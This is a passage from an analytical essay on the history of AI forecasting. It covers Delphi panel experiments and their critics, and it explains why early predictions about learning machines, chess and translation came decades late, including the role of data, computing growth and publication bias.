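Dalkey also compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion. Two groups of five graduate students answered twenty questions, with each group using questionnaires for half and discussion for the other half. Questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on 7. The same calculation gives 36/20 = 1.8, which is well within the range of chance. Dalkey based his conclusion that discussion usually did harm on the combined results of several experiments.

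He then looked for why feedback helped. Students who kept their first answer had generally been more accurate than those who changed it. If the right answer is 100, and half the group averages 110 while the other half averages 190, the whole group averages 150. If the first half keeps its answers and the second half moves halfway towards the group average, to 170, the new group average is 140, which is more accurate even if nobody has learned anything about telephones.

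This was only part of the explanation. Among students who started equally far from the median, those whose answers were further from the truth moved more. But the pull of the median was much stronger. Dalkey concluded that the answers converged too much, because accuracy improved less than the narrower range suggested. His evidence supports Sackman on this point.

When students answered a second time a day later without feedback, nine group answers improved and nine got worse, so reconsidering alone did not make the groups more accurate overall. Adding written reasons to the numerical feedback did not improve accuracy either. Gordon and Helmer regretted giving dissenters too little chance to argue their case, but Dalkey's result gives little reason to think that more argument would have corrected their panel's dates.

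Sackman accepted little of this. He pointed out that the subjects were students estimating existing facts. He also criticised an experiment in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and ordinary groups on two, but the ordinary groups had no leader and a fixed timetable. In another study, on the labour needed to write software, face-to-face groups did better. Sackman also recalled a Delphi panel of seven that had agreed, after four rounds, that Adlai Stevenson would win the 1952 presidential election, which Dwight Eisenhower won.

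Two defenders of Delphi replied to Sackman in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many studies were badly done but said that Sackman had confused poor applications with the method itself. Joseph Coates, in *In Defense of Delphi*, thought Sackman had misunderstood the method's purpose, which was to help people reach a considered judgement where no scientific knowledge was available. Coates's defence did not settle whether the forecast dates were accurate.

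Eisbernd, a US Air Force major, made a more practical argument in *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department* (1974). He observed that planners cannot avoid forecasting and can only choose whether to do it openly, where others can examine the forecasts, or unconsciously in one person's head. He added that trend extrapolation also depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the curve and decide how long it will hold. He did not consider Delphi a panacea. His argument supports publishing forecasts, but it doesn't require Delphi's repeated rounds, because the results of a one-round survey can be published too.

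Later comparisons favour Delphi over other ways of getting an answer from a group. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups beat a simple combination of independent answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. A better procedure can therefore improve a group's answer, but these experiments mostly used questions that people could check within months. They do not show that any procedure would have helped forecasters in 1964 predict accurately when learning machines would arrive.

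### Which explanation fits which error?

Ambiguous wording explains why one forecast can receive very different scores. RAND's learning computer was four years late on a loose reading and at least forty years late on the strictest. The Japanese panels' forecasts look cautious or reckless depending on how much a partial result counts. But ambiguity does not explain the errors in clear forecasts, such as Simon and Newell's computer chess champion and RAND's IQ machine, which were both easy to recognise and came decades late.

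**Panel selection** explains some differences between groups. People at conferences on general AI, for example, were much surer than the most-cited authors that machines would go from human level to far above it within thirty years. It is harder to blame selection for the large early errors, because experts and outsiders tended to make the same ones. Adding people to a panel removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose that everyone shares a mistake that makes their dates 20 years too early, and that individual dates also scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 15 years. The typical error in the average of *n* answers is then

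√(20² + 15²/*n*).

That gives 25 years for one person, 20.4 for a panel of 15 and 20.0 for a panel of 150.

Choosing better experts would have helped only if enough of them had not shared the mistake. Some people did not share it, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the methods then in use. Muehlhauser judged its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. However, adding one critic like Dreyfus to a panel of fifteen would hardly have changed the median forecast.

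The most likely shared mistake was a wrong idea of how machines would learn. Many early researchers expected to discover the principles of thought and write them into a program. Some believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Others expected to find out soon how the mind worked, as the Japanese panels still did in 1991. If either group was right, only insight and programming remained, and clever people might finish that work in twenty years.

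The methods that eventually worked used networks that learned from examples how to recognise a face or understand a sentence, so nobody had to write down how people do it. This explains why translation, conversation and IQ tests all came decades later than forecast, and why several of them arrived within a few years of one another. It also explains why RAND's panel was much more accurate if its "learning computer" is read loosely enough to include a mail filter, which needs only a narrow form of learning.

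Shannon came closer than most to seeing the difficulty. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer, whose individual components had no easily described function. He thought such a computer might be very hard to invent. He correctly expected nothing spectacular from artificial neural networks in the next decade or two, but thought they had a long-range future.

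This explanation is incomplete because Rosenblatt already had a learning network in 1958. If RAND's panel had trusted such networks, it might have given even earlier dates. To forecast accurately, its members would also have needed to know how much data and computing a network requires.

**Data and computing power** affected the early and late forecasts in opposite ways. Faster growth than expected brings a machine sooner, so it cannot explain why the early forecasts were too early. Those forecasters underestimated how much a learning machine would need. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. The 704 did about 12,000 arithmetic operations a second. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, which would have taken a 704

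3 × 10²³ / 12,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds,

or about 800 billion years. A smartphone from 2015 was 2.9 million times as fast as the 704, by a comparison that Muehlhauser cites, and would still have needed more than a quarter of a million years.

The shortage of data was just as severe. In 1964 researchers at Brown University completed a pioneering computer-readable collection of American English, which contained about a million words. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words and parts of words. A panel could have imagined much faster computers, as Kahn and Wiener did, without imagining that people would put so much writing and so many photographs online.

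Faster growth in computing explains the recent underestimates. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that the computing used to train leading AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Over ten years, computing grows 64-fold (2⁶) at the old rate and about a million-fold (2²⁰) at the new one. A researcher who extended the old trend in 2010 would have underestimated the computing used in 2020 by a factor of roughly 16,000. Companies achieved most of the extra growth by spending more on each system, which forecasters could not have predicted from any law of chip-making.

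Shannon had described both kinds of error in 1963. He wrote that people tend to extend the past in a straight line, although science and technology often grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually too conservative. He also wrote that people cannot foresee sudden "mutations", so they predict faster trains but dismiss the aeroplane.

### What the surviving record may hide

Researchers can score only the old forecasts that someone published and kept. Sackman estimated that several hundred Delphi studies existed by 1974 and noted that many were proprietary or otherwise inaccessible. IBM kept its detailed analysis of learning programs confidential. Companies may have had better forecasts than the public ones, especially for products they planned to build, or worse ones that they preferred not to release.

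Organisers also removed items before anyone could score them. RAND, for example, dropped an item about robots that explore, which would have tested whether its panel understood machines that choose their own actions.

For individual predictions, the selection probably makes past researchers look more optimistic than they were. Suppose that in 1965, 20 out of 100 researchers expected human-level machines within twenty years. If half of those 20 published a date but only one in twenty of the other 80 did, the record would contain ten early dates and four late ones. Thus 71 per cent of the published forecasts would be optimistic, although only 20 per cent of the researchers were. Journalists then repeat the boldest forecasts, as they did with the one that *Life* attributed to Minsky.
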